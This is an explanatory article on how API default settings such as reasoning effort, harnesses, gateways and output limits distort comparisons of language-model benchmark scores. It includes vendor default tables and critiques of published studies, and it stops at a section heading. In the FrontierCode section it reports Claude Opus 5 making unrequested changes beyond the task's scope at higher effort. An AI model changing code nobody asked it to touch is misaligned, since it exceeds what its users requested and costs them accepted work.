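# Fair comparison of LLM evaluation results: how default API settings distort benchmark scores

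## What does a benchmark score measure when a model is called through an API?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Researchers run large language models on benchmarks to measure and compare what the models can do, and people use the scores in launch announcements, purchasing decisions and policy papers. Most of the leading models run only on their makers' computers, so the evaluator's program has to send each task over the internet to the vendor, the company that serves the model, and get an answer back. It does this through the vendor's API (application programming interface), a published format for requests from one program to another. Every request includes settings along with the task, and the settings affect the score.

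A benchmark score can depend heavily on the setup used to run the model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without rules or instructions, and its score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people need. Both runs used the same model but differed in the harness, which is the software around the model that sends prompts, supplies tools, sets limits and collects answers.

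ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, describes both versions in its testing policy. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward the notes it selects. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses vendor-designed features that preserve the model's reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a study of the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, attributes the difference to memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.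 OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize later found a gap in the same direction in its own runs of a newer OpenAI model.

ARC Prize used a plain setup because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that goes into building a system for one task. The Decoder reports a test in which Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is a good argument against harnesses written for particular games. It is a weaker argument against the adapter, because keeping a model's reasoning is useful in any long task and gives the model no information about the puzzle.

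The choice also changes the ranking. In Faisal's results under the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first at 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra second, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon third at 49.8%. With its adapter, Argon scored 97.5%. Faisal gives no adapter score for Fable, so ranking the models by their highest reported scores would put Fable last.

ARC Prize publishes the two results separately and labels each with its harness, so readers can see this difference. An API default, the value a vendor applies when a request omits a setting, can also make two scores differ, but usually no label records it. It doesn't appear in the evaluator's code either, because the evaluator never set it.

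### From request to score

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, is simple enough to follow from start to finish. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the vendors, uses it as its example when explaining how evaluations go wrong.

The harness builds the prompt by inserting a question and its four possible answers into a template, which contains the instructions for the model. These instructions vary. One OpenAI library uses a template with instructions to think step by step and finish with a line in a prescribed form, while the template in a later OpenAI repository calls for only the letter of the right option.

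The harness then builds a request that contains the prompt and the name of the model. The request can also contain parameters, which are named fields that control how the model runs. Temperature, for instance, controls how random the choice of each next token is. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, either a short word or a piece of a longer one. Other parameters set how much the model reasons, how long its response may be and whether it may search the web. Most parameters are optional, and the vendor fills in the ones that the evaluator leaves empty. The model's configuration is the full set of settings it runs under, whether the evaluator or the vendor chose them.

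Before it answers, a current model usually generates reasoning tokens, the text in which it works through the problem. Vendors tend to hide this text from the customer and bill it as output. Many let the customer influence how much the model reasons by setting a reasoning effort, a named level such as low, medium or high that does not fix the number of tokens. If the request allows web search, the model can also search, retrieve text from the pages it finds, reason about it and search again. Retrieval depth is the amount of text it retrieves this way for one task. On a multiple-choice science question, a few searches might turn up the missing fact, or the question itself with its answer.

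The visible answer comes after the reasoning. Both normally count towards the output limit, the maximum number of tokens in one response, so a model that reasons for too long can hit the limit before it names an option. This is called truncation, and it is a real risk on a test of this kind. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, and excluded hosting companies with lower limits.

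Finally, the harness grades the response. For GPQA-Diamond, it usually extracts the chosen letter with a short pattern-matching rule and compares it with the answer key. Coding benchmarks run the model's code against tests, and some benchmarks of factual questions use a second language model to judge the answer. The score is the share of answers marked correct. The harness can mark a truncated answer, or a correct one in an unexpected format, as wrong, and it can give the same credit for an answer the model found on the web as for one it knew.

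A benchmark score therefore measures a model under a particular configuration, written S(A, a) for model A and configuration a.

### What the gap between two scores contains

Suppose an evaluator tests two vendors' models without specifying the reasoning setting, and the vendors fill in different default values. The setting is then a confound because it varies along with the model, so the evaluator can't tell how much of any difference in scores comes from each.

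A little algebra separates the parts. Let model A run under configuration a and model B under configuration b, and let c be any configuration under which both could run. Then

S(A,a) − S(B,b) = [S(A,c) − S(B,c)] + [S(A,a) − S(A,c)] − [S(B,b) − S(B,c)]

The bracket S(A,c) − S(B,c) is the difference between the models under the same settings, c. S(A,a) − S(A,c) is what A gains or loses by running under a instead of c, and S(B,b) − S(B,c) is the corresponding amount for B. The equation is always true because the terms containing c cancel. A test under default settings yields only S(A,a) and S(B,b), and the model difference can't be calculated from those two scores alone.

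In an invented example, model A scores 60 at its default of medium effort and 66 at high effort, while model B scores 63 at its default of high effort. Under defaults, B leads by 3 points. If c is high effort, the model difference is 66 − 63, or 3 points in A's favour. A loses 6 points by running at medium and B loses nothing, so the evaluator sees a difference of 3 − 6 − 0 = −3. A table of the default scores would therefore rank the models in the wrong order, even though each score is correct.

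Margins this thin are common among the leading models. Fable 5.2 leads the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis at its maximum reasoning level. At the xhigh level, it ties with its rivals at 62, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The same arithmetic applies to a widely seen comparison between GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC-AGI-3 scores that circulated were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness, and acknowledged that TNW's own launch coverage had printed both scores without saying so. Under the standard harness, Astra scored at most 62.7%. With that harness as c, the 92.1-point gap splits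 into a model difference of 54.9 points and a harness effect of 37.2 points, about two fifths of the gap.

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces chance error but does not shrink the confound from API settings. A single run on 198 questions with a score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points. A larger benchmark would lower that error, but the evaluator would only become more certain of a score that still reflects both the model and its settings.

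The effect of a setting can also change with the harness, so an evaluator cannot measure it once and subtract it from every later score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results by reasoning effort. Under the standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort raised the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapter, every level from medium upwards scored between 98.4% and 99.9%, and TNW reports 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. The adapter scores varied so little partly because a score of 98% has almost no room to rise. Even so, an evaluator who had measured the effect of effort in one harness would have predicted it badly in the other.

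The difference between models also depends on c. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points under the standard harness and by 2.5 points when each runs with an adapter. The adapter comparison does not strictly use a common configuration, because each adapter uses features that the model's own vendor designed.

The equation's weak point is its assumption that a common c exists. Each vendor decides what its levels mean, so the two models in the invented example may not have had equivalent settings even though both ran at "high". One model's "high" may use several times as many reasoning tokens as another's, and one vendor may offer a level that the other lacks. An evaluator can instead plot each model's score against a measurable quantity, such as tokens or money, though this also requires choices.

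### Comparing models and comparing products

Whether a difference in settings is an error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A model comparison is meant to show which model is more capable, other things being equal, so a difference in defaults is a confound. A product comparison measures what users get from each vendor's service as delivered, including its defaults and search tool, so overriding the defaults would spoil the result. A developer who plans to call an API with only a prompt has good reason to care about the 60 and the 63, and little reason to care about the 66.

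Evaluators already make a similar distinction. Epoch AI recommends using one standardised harness to compare models on multi-step tasks, and using the leading commercial products to find out how far the frontier has advanced. ARC Prize writes that its two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions".

OpenAI instead advises people who compare models to rely on evaluations that retain reasoning and use compaction, because those settings best match real use in its own products. That reason applies to comparisons of products. OpenAI makes a better argument in the same post. It trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that deletes the reasoning puts them in a situation they were not trained for. A shared configuration can therefore handicap one model more than another, and its fairness depends on how well it suits each model.

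Benchmark scores mislead when a score meant to measure a model is used to describe the product customers can buy, or the reverse. According to TNW, OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on a security benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5% after the Astra launch, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that is not commercially available for Sol. The higher score may reflect something about the model, but it doesn't measure what a customer can buy.

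### The three settings among other sources of variation

The settings that matter most for the problem of defaults are how much a model reasons, how much it retrieves from the web, and how much it may write, but many other factors also affect a score. Epoch AI divides the factors behind a benchmark result into benchmark setup and model access. Benchmark setup covers the prompt, sampling parameters such as temperature, the scaffold (Epoch AI's term for the harness that operates an agent), the agent's environment, and the scoring. Model access covers the API, the code library used to call it, any aggregator that passes requests on to several vendors, the company hosting the model, and the software and hardware the model runs on.

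How much a score changes depends on which part of the setup changes. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference too small to be statistically significant on so few questions. Scaffolds had a larger effect. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to repair real software, switching the scaffold changed the score by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. For open models, which many companies host, the choice of host can matter even more. A chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* shows GLM-4.6 scoring around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with some hosts and below 40% with others. Much of that gap came from failed requests, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers in this test.

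Scores vary even more when small models are tested on small benchmarks. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine open models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. Changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in sampling, produced standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the largest on sets of 30 and 40 problems. Changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15%. These figures can't be assumed to hold for large commercial models, but they are a reason to be cautious about any short test run only once.

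Epoch AI's scheme has no separate stage for reasoning, retrieval or output length, but covers them within several other stages. Web search appears under the environment, because an agent with access to the open web may find the benchmark's answers there. Output limits appear under the host, because some hosts cut responses off below the limit they advertise. Reasoning effort appears as a transmission fault, because the aggregator OpenRouter failed to pass the setting correctly to Amazon's hosting service. As a result, an evaluator who requested three effort levels would have tested only one configuration, and gpt-oss performed the same at all three.

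Evaluators can average out the effect of the seed by repeating runs, and those who write the scaffold can use the same one for every model. Reasoning, retrieval and output length are harder to control because the vendor supplies any value the evaluator doesn't set, and an evaluator who sets all three must still use each vendor's own units.

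## What does each API do when the reasoning setting is left out?

Vendors share no convention for the default reasoning level, and most don't use a single default across their own models. OpenAI describes defaults as "model-dependent rather than universal" in its guide to reasoning models.

The table lists defaults that the vendors documented as of November 2026. The OpenAI rows come from that guide and OpenAI's *Model guidance*, and the Anthropic rows come from Anthropic's *Effort* documentation page. The Google rows combine Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon*, *Gemini thinking* and *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) with a table in Google's cloud documentation. Anthropic and Google call reasoning "thinking".

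| Model | Parameter | Allowed values | Default | Can a request turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | `reasoning.effort` | include none, low, medium | medium | yes |
| GPT-5.6 | `reasoning.effort` | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | `reasoning.effort` | exclude none and minimal | medium | no |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | `output_config.effort` | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | no |
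| Claude Opus 5.5 | `output_config.effort` | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | no |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | `output_config.effort` | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | only the reasoning before it starts to respond, and only up to high effort |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | `output_config.effort` | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | yes, up to high effort |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon | `thinking_level` | low, medium, high | medium | no level below low |
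| Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Hydrogen | `thinking_level` | low, medium, high, xhigh | high | no level below low |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | `thinking_level` | low, medium, high | medium | no level below low |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | `thinking_level` | minimal, low, medium, high | minimal | not completely |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | `thinking_level` | low, medium, high | high | no |

OpenAI also lists medium as the default for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. That list does not include GPT-6.2 Astra, the model OpenAI recommends for most reasoning work, so evaluators should set that model's reasoning effort explicitly.

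GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models reject requests that set reasoning effort to `none`. TNW reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with that setting, but nobody could repeat the run on the API as OpenAI now documents it. OpenAI may have changed the accepted values after launch, or the testers may have had access that ordinary customers lack.

An evaluator who calls Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon with only a prompt gets high effort from one and medium from the other. That is the same mismatch as in the invented example of models A and B.

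Defaults also differ between models from the same vendor. Google describes Gemini 4 Hydrogen as built for speed and efficiency, and it defaults to high, while Argon, which Google launched as its most capable model, defaults to medium. Argon's cybersecurity version defaults to high, so comparing it with standard Argon at default settings would also measure a difference in effort. Similarly, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, although Sonnet costs half as much per token, according to the price list in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*.

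These defaults make sense for the vendors, who have no reason to choose settings that make their models easy to compare. OpenAI describes medium as a balance of latency, performance and cost, which is what most customers want from a request they haven't tuned.

For at least one model, the provider's documentation gives conflicting defaults. Google's developer documentation lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as not thinking unless the request turns thinking on. *Thinking*, a page for Google's cloud platform customers, lists the default as automatic thinking of up to 8,192 tokens. Either the two services treat the model differently or one of the pages is wrong. An evaluator could check by sending a request without the reasoning setting and reading the reasoning token count in the response.

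### Defaults that change with the version

Many evaluators compare a new model with its predecessor to see how much it improved. The default reasoning setting can differ between the two, as it can between vendors, even though the parameter has the same name and the script hardly changes.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, with a default of high. Opus 5.5, which reached Google's cloud platform on September 22 according to Google's release notes, defaults to medium. Anthropic points this out to its customers: a request that omits the setting "runs one level lower" on the new model. Someone who replaces `claude-opus-5` with `claude-opus-5-5` in a script and changes nothing else therefore measures

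S(Opus 5.5, medium) − S(Opus 5, high)

If more effort raises scores on the benchmark in question, this understates the improvement, and a real gain could look like a tie.

Google has both lowered and raised the default reasoning level of its faster models. Gemini 3 Flash Preview defaulted to high, but *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists a new default of medium under "Behavioral changes". The default stayed at medium through Gemini 3.8 Flash, then returned to high in Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for which Google publishes guidance on migrating from 3.8 Flash. A chart of these models' scores at default settings would therefore mix the effects of better models with those of changes in reasoning level.

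OpenAI's change was larger. GPT-5.1 defaulted to none, so it did no reasoning unless the request asked for it, whereas GPT-5.5 defaults to medium.

OpenAI also changed a less visible default, which controls whether a model can use its reasoning from earlier turns. Before GPT-5.6, the API left that reasoning out of the model's input. With GPT-5.6, the API includes it by default if the harness links each request to the previous response or sends the full history back. If such a harness leaves the setting out, GPT-5.6 can use its earlier reasoning but GPT-5.5 cannot. Retained reasoning was one of the two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, so this default could matter a good deal on long tasks. The API reports in each response which behaviour it applied.

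Setting the old and the new model to the same level helps, but it doesn't guarantee that they reason the same amount. Anthropic calibrated the levels differently for Sonnet 5.5 than for Sonnet 5, so the same level produces different amounts of thinking. It describes Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high, and it reports that Opus 4.7 keeps to its effort level more strictly than Opus 4.6 did, especially at low and medium. OpenAI advises customers who move to GPT-5.6 to test their old level and the one below it, because the newer model can often maintain quality with fewer tokens. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both default to medium, but they may use quite different amounts of reasoning at that level.

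### What an effort level means

An effort level works more like an instruction than a quantity. Anthropic calls the level in its API "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The effort value becomes part of the prompt, and the model then decides, for each request, whether to reason and how deeply. At high effort it almost always reasons, at medium it may skip reasoning on simple questions, and at low it keeps reasoning to a minimum.

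The number of reasoning tokens therefore depends on the task as well as the level. OpenAI's models also adapt to the task at every level, and OpenAI says they usually use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Two models set to high could use similar amounts on an easy benchmark and very different amounts on a hard one, so there is no fixed rate for converting one vendor's levels to another's.

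The high setting also sits at a different place on each scale. On GPT-5.6, it is the fourth of six levels, below xhigh and max. On the current Claude models, it is the third of five. Its meaning varies even within the Gemini 4 family. On Argon, high is the top level, and Google describes it as using the maximum thinking capacity. Hydrogen also has an xhigh level, and in documentation that covers Hydrogen, Google describes high as a large reasoning budget and reserves the maximum for xhigh.

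The vendors also disagree on what effort should control. Anthropic's setting applies to every token in the response, including the visible text and calls to tools such as web search. At lower effort, a Claude model makes fewer tool calls and combines several operations into one, so in a test with web access the effort level can affect how much the model searches as well as how much it thinks. The setting's reach varies by model, though. Anthropic says effort "barely changes" the length of replies on Fable 5.2 and recommends controlling length through the prompt instead.

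OpenAI divides these functions among separate settings. `reasoning.effort` guides how much the model thinks, and `text.verbosity` sets how detailed the visible answer should be. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a pro mode, in which the API does more model work before returning a single answer and bills for all the tokens. The default is standard mode. Mode and effort are independent, and GPT-5.6 defaults to medium effort in both modes. A results table that lists only "GPT-5.6, medium" therefore doesn't show which mode produced the score, though the two modes use quite different amounts of computation.

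Earlier interfaces made reasoning settings easier to compare across vendors because they accepted a budget in tokens. Requests to the Gemini 2.5 models could specify a thinking budget, which ranged from 128 to 32,768 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some older Claude models also accept a token budget. An evaluator could ask two vendors' models for 8,000 reasoning tokens each, and the requests would mean roughly the same thing, although neither model would use exactly that many. Google warned that a model might overshoot or undershoot its budget.

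Vendors have been withdrawing the option to set a thinking budget. Google's API returns an error if a request sets one for Gemini 4 Neon or Hydrogen, and Anthropic tells users that they don't set one with adaptive thinking. All three vendors still provide fields for the number of reasoning tokens a response used, so evaluators can measure the amount of reasoning afterwards, but they can no longer request a particular amount on the newest models.

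### Gateways that translate the setting

Some evaluators use an aggregator, also called a gateway, instead of calling each vendor directly. The gateway accepts requests in one format for many vendors' models, so a single script can run the whole benchmark. But it has to translate the evaluator's reasoning setting into each vendor's terms, and the translation can be crude.

Vercel's *AI Gateway Google and Vertex Reasoning* documents one such translation. On Gemini 3 models, the gateway's shared effort setting leaves low unchanged and converts every other level to high. An evaluator who requests medium from Gemini 3.8 Flash gets high, which is one level above Google's default. One who requests minimal, to test the model with as little reasoning as possible, also gets high. An evaluator who compares the model's scores at low, medium and high has tested only two configurations, and will probably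 conclude that the model stops improving at medium.

For Gemini 2.5 models, the gateway converts the effort level into a token budget, so Vercel, not Google, decides how many tokens "medium" allows. A request can avoid this conversion by including Google's own setting, which overrides the shared one, but an evaluator has to know about the problem to do this. The gateway's catalogue lists the levels each model accepts but not the default.

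Vercel's translation is documented, unlike the OpenRouter fault that Epoch AI found. In that case, scores stayed flat across effort levels, which is easy to misread as a finding about the model. Counting reasoning tokens is a better check, since a model should usually generate more of them at a higher effort level. If the counts don't change between levels, the setting probably never reached the model.

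### Two studies with mismatched reasoning

In *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring*, Kokubu (2026) asked whether reasoning is worth its cost when models rate companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) disclosures. Four models read extracts from the reports of ten Japanese listed firms and scored each firm from 1 to 5 on three criteria. GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning on. Kokubu lists Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro as running with reasoning off, and says their vendors "do not expose a comparable parameter". GPT-5.5's scores differed from the other models' scores by 0.38 points on average, and Kokubu concludes that reasoning makes little difference to this task.

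The vendors' documentation contradicts this description for at least two of the three rivals. Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025), in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, announced Google's `thinking_level` parameter in November 2025, five months before Kokubu ran the experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro defaults to high, and Google states that customers cannot disable its thinking, so the model the paper lists as "off (default)" must have run at its highest reasoning level. The description is less wrong for Opus 4.7, because Kokubu did leave its thinking off. But that model also has an effort setting, which defaults to high and applies with or without thinking.

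DeepSeek V4 Pro may also have been reasoning. It produced an average of 2,329 output tokens per firm, compared with 528 for Opus 4.7, although the prompt asked both models for the same short list of scores and supporting passages. But a wordier answer would explain the difference equally well.

It also isn't clear how much reasoning GPT-5.5 was set to do. Kokubu gives its effort level as "full", which is not among the values in OpenAI's guide, and the model generated only about 440 reasoning tokens per firm. So Gemini reasoned at high and GPT-5.5 didn't reason much, in what was supposed to be a contrast between heavy reasoning by GPT-5.5 and none by its rivals. Gemini gave the same score as GPT-5.5 in 77% of cases, compared with 63% for Opus and 53% for DeepSeek. One might expect that if both were reasoning, but each percentage is based on only 30 scores.

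Token counts would probably have revealed the error, but the Gemini responses Kokubu recorded contained no usage data. Kokubu therefore estimated Gemini's output from the visible text, which doesn't include hidden reasoning.

The cost comparison has a similar weakness. GPT-5.5 cost $0.849 per firm, 5.6 times as much as the other three models combined, and the paper attributes this to reasoning. But the 440 reasoning tokens would have to cost roughly $1,600 per million to account for the difference of about 70 cents, while Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens. Something other than the recorded reasoning must explain most of the gap.

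Kokubu acknowledges that comparing different models is only a proxy for changing the setting on one model, and proposes running GPT-5.5 at two effort levels next. That would remove the confound, but it wouldn't show whether the scores are accurate, because the study only measures how much the models agree with each other.

Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Privacy Conductor* and described it correctly. They tested whether language models can be trusted to write access rules for confidential documents. Three Anthropic models and three OpenAI models labelled 105 synthetic documents, mostly from a medical clinic, with a sensitivity level and a list of the roles allowed to read them. A fixed program then used the labels to permit or refuse 2,520 possible requests. Each model labelled the documents five times so the researchers could count how many decisions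 changed between rounds.

In the study by Thornton and colleagues, the Anthropic models all reasoned. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 adjusted their own amount of reasoning, while Haiku 4.5 had an explicit budget. The OpenAI models were all versions of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI counts among its reasoning models, but no reasoning tokens were reported for any call. Thornton and colleagues write that no reasoning setting is directly equivalent across the two families, and that this "confounds any cross-provider claim".

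The warning matters because the gap between the vendors was wide. Across rounds, 96 to 124 decisions changed for the Anthropic models with reasoning on, compared with 13 to 40 for the OpenAI models. A reader could easily have attributed the gap to OpenAI's models being more consistent, or to reasoning making models less consistent.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers added a seventh configuration, Opus 4.8 with thinking turned off. The number of changed decisions fell only from 115 to 108, still far above the 40 for GPT-5.4, so reasoning explains little of the gap for this model and task. Sampling also differed. The researchers set the temperature to 0 for the OpenAI models wherever the API allowed it, but Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 reject sampling settings. Some of the instability in Anthropic's models may therefore come from randomness that the researchers could not turn off.

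The extra configuration worked because "no reasoning" means nearly the same thing at every vendor, unlike "medium" or "high". With thinking off, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 almost share a common configuration c, at least for reasoning. Evaluators are losing this option on the strongest models. Thinking is always on in Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the `none` setting, and the lowest setting Gemini 4 Argon accepts is `low`.

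## How much do scores change with the amount of reasoning?

Two settings control how much a model can reason on a benchmark, and people often confuse them. Reasoning effort influences how much the model thinks in each response. The token budget limits the total tokens it can use across all calls on one task. The difference hardly matters on GPQA-Diamond, where the harness makes one call per question. On a software task, an agent may make a hundred calls to read files, edit them and run tests, stopping when it submits its work or the budget runs out. The effort level defaults to the vendor's setting, while the evaluator's harness normally sets the budget.

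Evaluators can vary the token budget and the effort setting separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has two charts for BrowseComp, a test of web research. One shows scores as the token budget rises from 1 million to 10 million, and the other shows scores as effort rises from low to max with the budget fixed at 10 million. The settings also interact, because a model at high effort tends to use up its budget sooner.

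### Reasoning within one response

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, measured how accuracy grows as a model reasons. They stopped open models at fixed points in their reasoning and took the answer each model favoured at that point. On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% with up to 512 reasoning tokens, 70.8% with up to 2,048 and 76.6% with up to 8,192. Letting it finish every question raised the score only to 76.8%. Most of the gain, about 20 points, came from the first 2,048 tokens.

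The same researchers tested the effort settings of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. They stopped each high-effort run at the length where a low- or medium-effort run on the same question had finished. At that length, the lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. When the high-effort runs could finish, they recovered and could reach higher final accuracy. At 512 tokens, most of lower effort's advantage came from runs that had already finished. Where both runs were still going, the differences were smaller and mixed. Lower effort seems to make these models commit to an answer sooner, without making each token of reasoning more useful. A tight token limit can therefore reverse the ranking of effort levels.

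### Effort levels on commercial models

Commercial models show the same diminishing returns. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) tested it at four levels of reasoning effort on the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 44 at minimal effort, 64 at low, 67 at medium and 68 at high, while its token use varied 23-fold across the levels. The move from minimal to low effort produced 20 of the 24 points gained.

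The table below gives results for newer models. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index and doesn't list token counts. The rest come from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Epoch AI describes Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, as a set of ambiguous tasks, most involving several files, from real editing sessions.

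| Model and benchmark | Effort | Cost per task | Tokens per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Intelligence Index | low | $0.18 | – | 51 |
| | medium | $0.29 | – | 56 |
| | high | $0.43 | – | 57 |
| | xhigh | $0.63 | – | 59 |
| | max | $0.95 | – | 61 |
| Claude Opus 5, CursorBench 3.2 | medium | $3.29 | 23,612 | 64.3% |
| | high | $3.91 | 27,932 | 66.7% |
| | xhigh | $7.35 | 54,239 | 69.3% |
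| | max | $8.23 | 61,838 | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, CursorBench 4.0 | medium | $2.91 | 37,954 | 52.5% |
| | high | $3.97 | 53,078 | 56.0% |
| | xhigh | $6.98 | 101,083 | 56.0% |
| | max | $13.43 | 218,363 | 57.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, CursorBench 4.0 | low | $4.09 | – | 50.6% |
| | medium | $4.39 | 103,600 | 52.8% |
| | high | $4.57 | 109,500 | 52.9% |

Scores are comparable only within one version of a benchmark. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 because Cursor replaced version 3.2 of its benchmark with a harder test, not because the model got worse. The Intelligence Index has changed too. Dubach lists Sol at 61 at max effort, while an Artificial Analysis (2026) article from September implies 47 for the same model at the same effort level.

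The effect of reasoning effort on scores varies a lot between models. Going from medium to max raises Opus 5.5's score by 5.3 points and multiplies its cost by 4.6. Argon's scores at low and high differ by 2.3 points, and its costs differ by 12%. Setting Argon to high instead of medium makes almost no difference on this test.

Opus 5.5 thinks longer at higher effort settings, but much of the extra effort goes into taking more steps. Cursor reports that the model averaged 54 steps per task at medium and 185 at max, 3.4 times as many, while tokens per step rose only from about 700 to about 1,200. This is expected, since the effort setting also governs tool calls.

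Reasoning effort can change scores more on harder tests. Anthropic ran Opus 5 on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult command-line tasks for agents. The model scored 25% at low effort, 39% at high, 44.4% at xhigh and about 43% at max. It used 19% fewer output tokens at high than at xhigh, and 64% fewer at low. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score in the same harness was 37.5%, at max effort. Opus 5 beat that score by about 7 points at xhigh and by 1.5 points at high, its default, but was 12.5 points below it at low.

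Raising reasoning effort changes scores less near the top of the effort scale, as with GPT-6 Astra's adapter scores on ARC-AGI-3. When ARC Prize ran Anthropic's Opus 5 on its two older puzzle benchmarks, raising effort from high to max left the ARC-AGI-1 score at 97.5% and increased the ARC-AGI-2 score from 88.3% to 90.4%.

Token counts confirm that reasoning levels don't match across vendors. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both set to max, tied at 53 on the Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis counted 27,000 output tokens per task for Astra and 78,000 for Fable. Levels with different names can also give equal scores. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 at medium matched Claude Opus 4.7 at max for about a quarter of the cost.

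### When more effort lowers the score

FrontierCode is a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 does worse with more effort. Cognition, a company that builds coding agents, made it with the maintainers of open-source projects. It tests whether a maintainer would accept the agent's change into the project (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Graders check whether the code works, as well as its style, its tests and its scope, meaning whether the agent changed only what the task required. Scope checks can restrict which files the agent touches and how many lines it changes. A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement that the maintainer has marked as a blocker.

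Opus 5 scored highest at medium effort on both the main set (53.4%) and the extended set (63.6%). Anthropic reports a decline above high effort and attributes it to unrequested changes, such as tidying up nearby code. A short instruction to stay within the task recovered performance on most of the affected tasks, though the published scores come from runs without it. Anthropic has an interest in a flattering explanation, but this one fits the grading rules well, because an agent can lose every point on a task by adding an improvement that nobody asked for.

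On CursorBench 3.2, the same model's score rose with each increase in reasoning level from medium to max. Both benchmarks test coding, so an evaluator can't predict from the subject matter whether more reasoning will raise or lower a score. That depends on whether the grading penalises the extra work.

LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*, which tracks Cognition's published data, lists medium as the best level for Opus 5.5 too, at 54.6%. For Opus 4.8, the blog Critical Insights notes a slight dip between xhigh and max, and suggests that the model sometimes abandons a right answer as it keeps reasoning. Unrequested changes could explain the dip equally well, and it is small enough that it could be chance.

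ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* (2025) gives an older example. OpenAI's o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more computation, scored 59.3% on ARC-AGI-1 at a cost of $4.16 per task, while plain o3 scored 60.8% at $0.50. The 1.5-point gap could easily be noise, but the extra spending did not raise the score on that test.

Lu and colleagues run each model five times at every available level and report its best level, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* uses the same rule for its chart. This usefully removes the vendor's default from the result, but the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high. The bias grows with the number of levels, which slightly favours vendors who offer more of them. If every level were equally good and each average had a random error of 1 point, picking the best of five would add about 1.2 points, and picking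 the best of three about 0.8.

### Token budgets for a whole task

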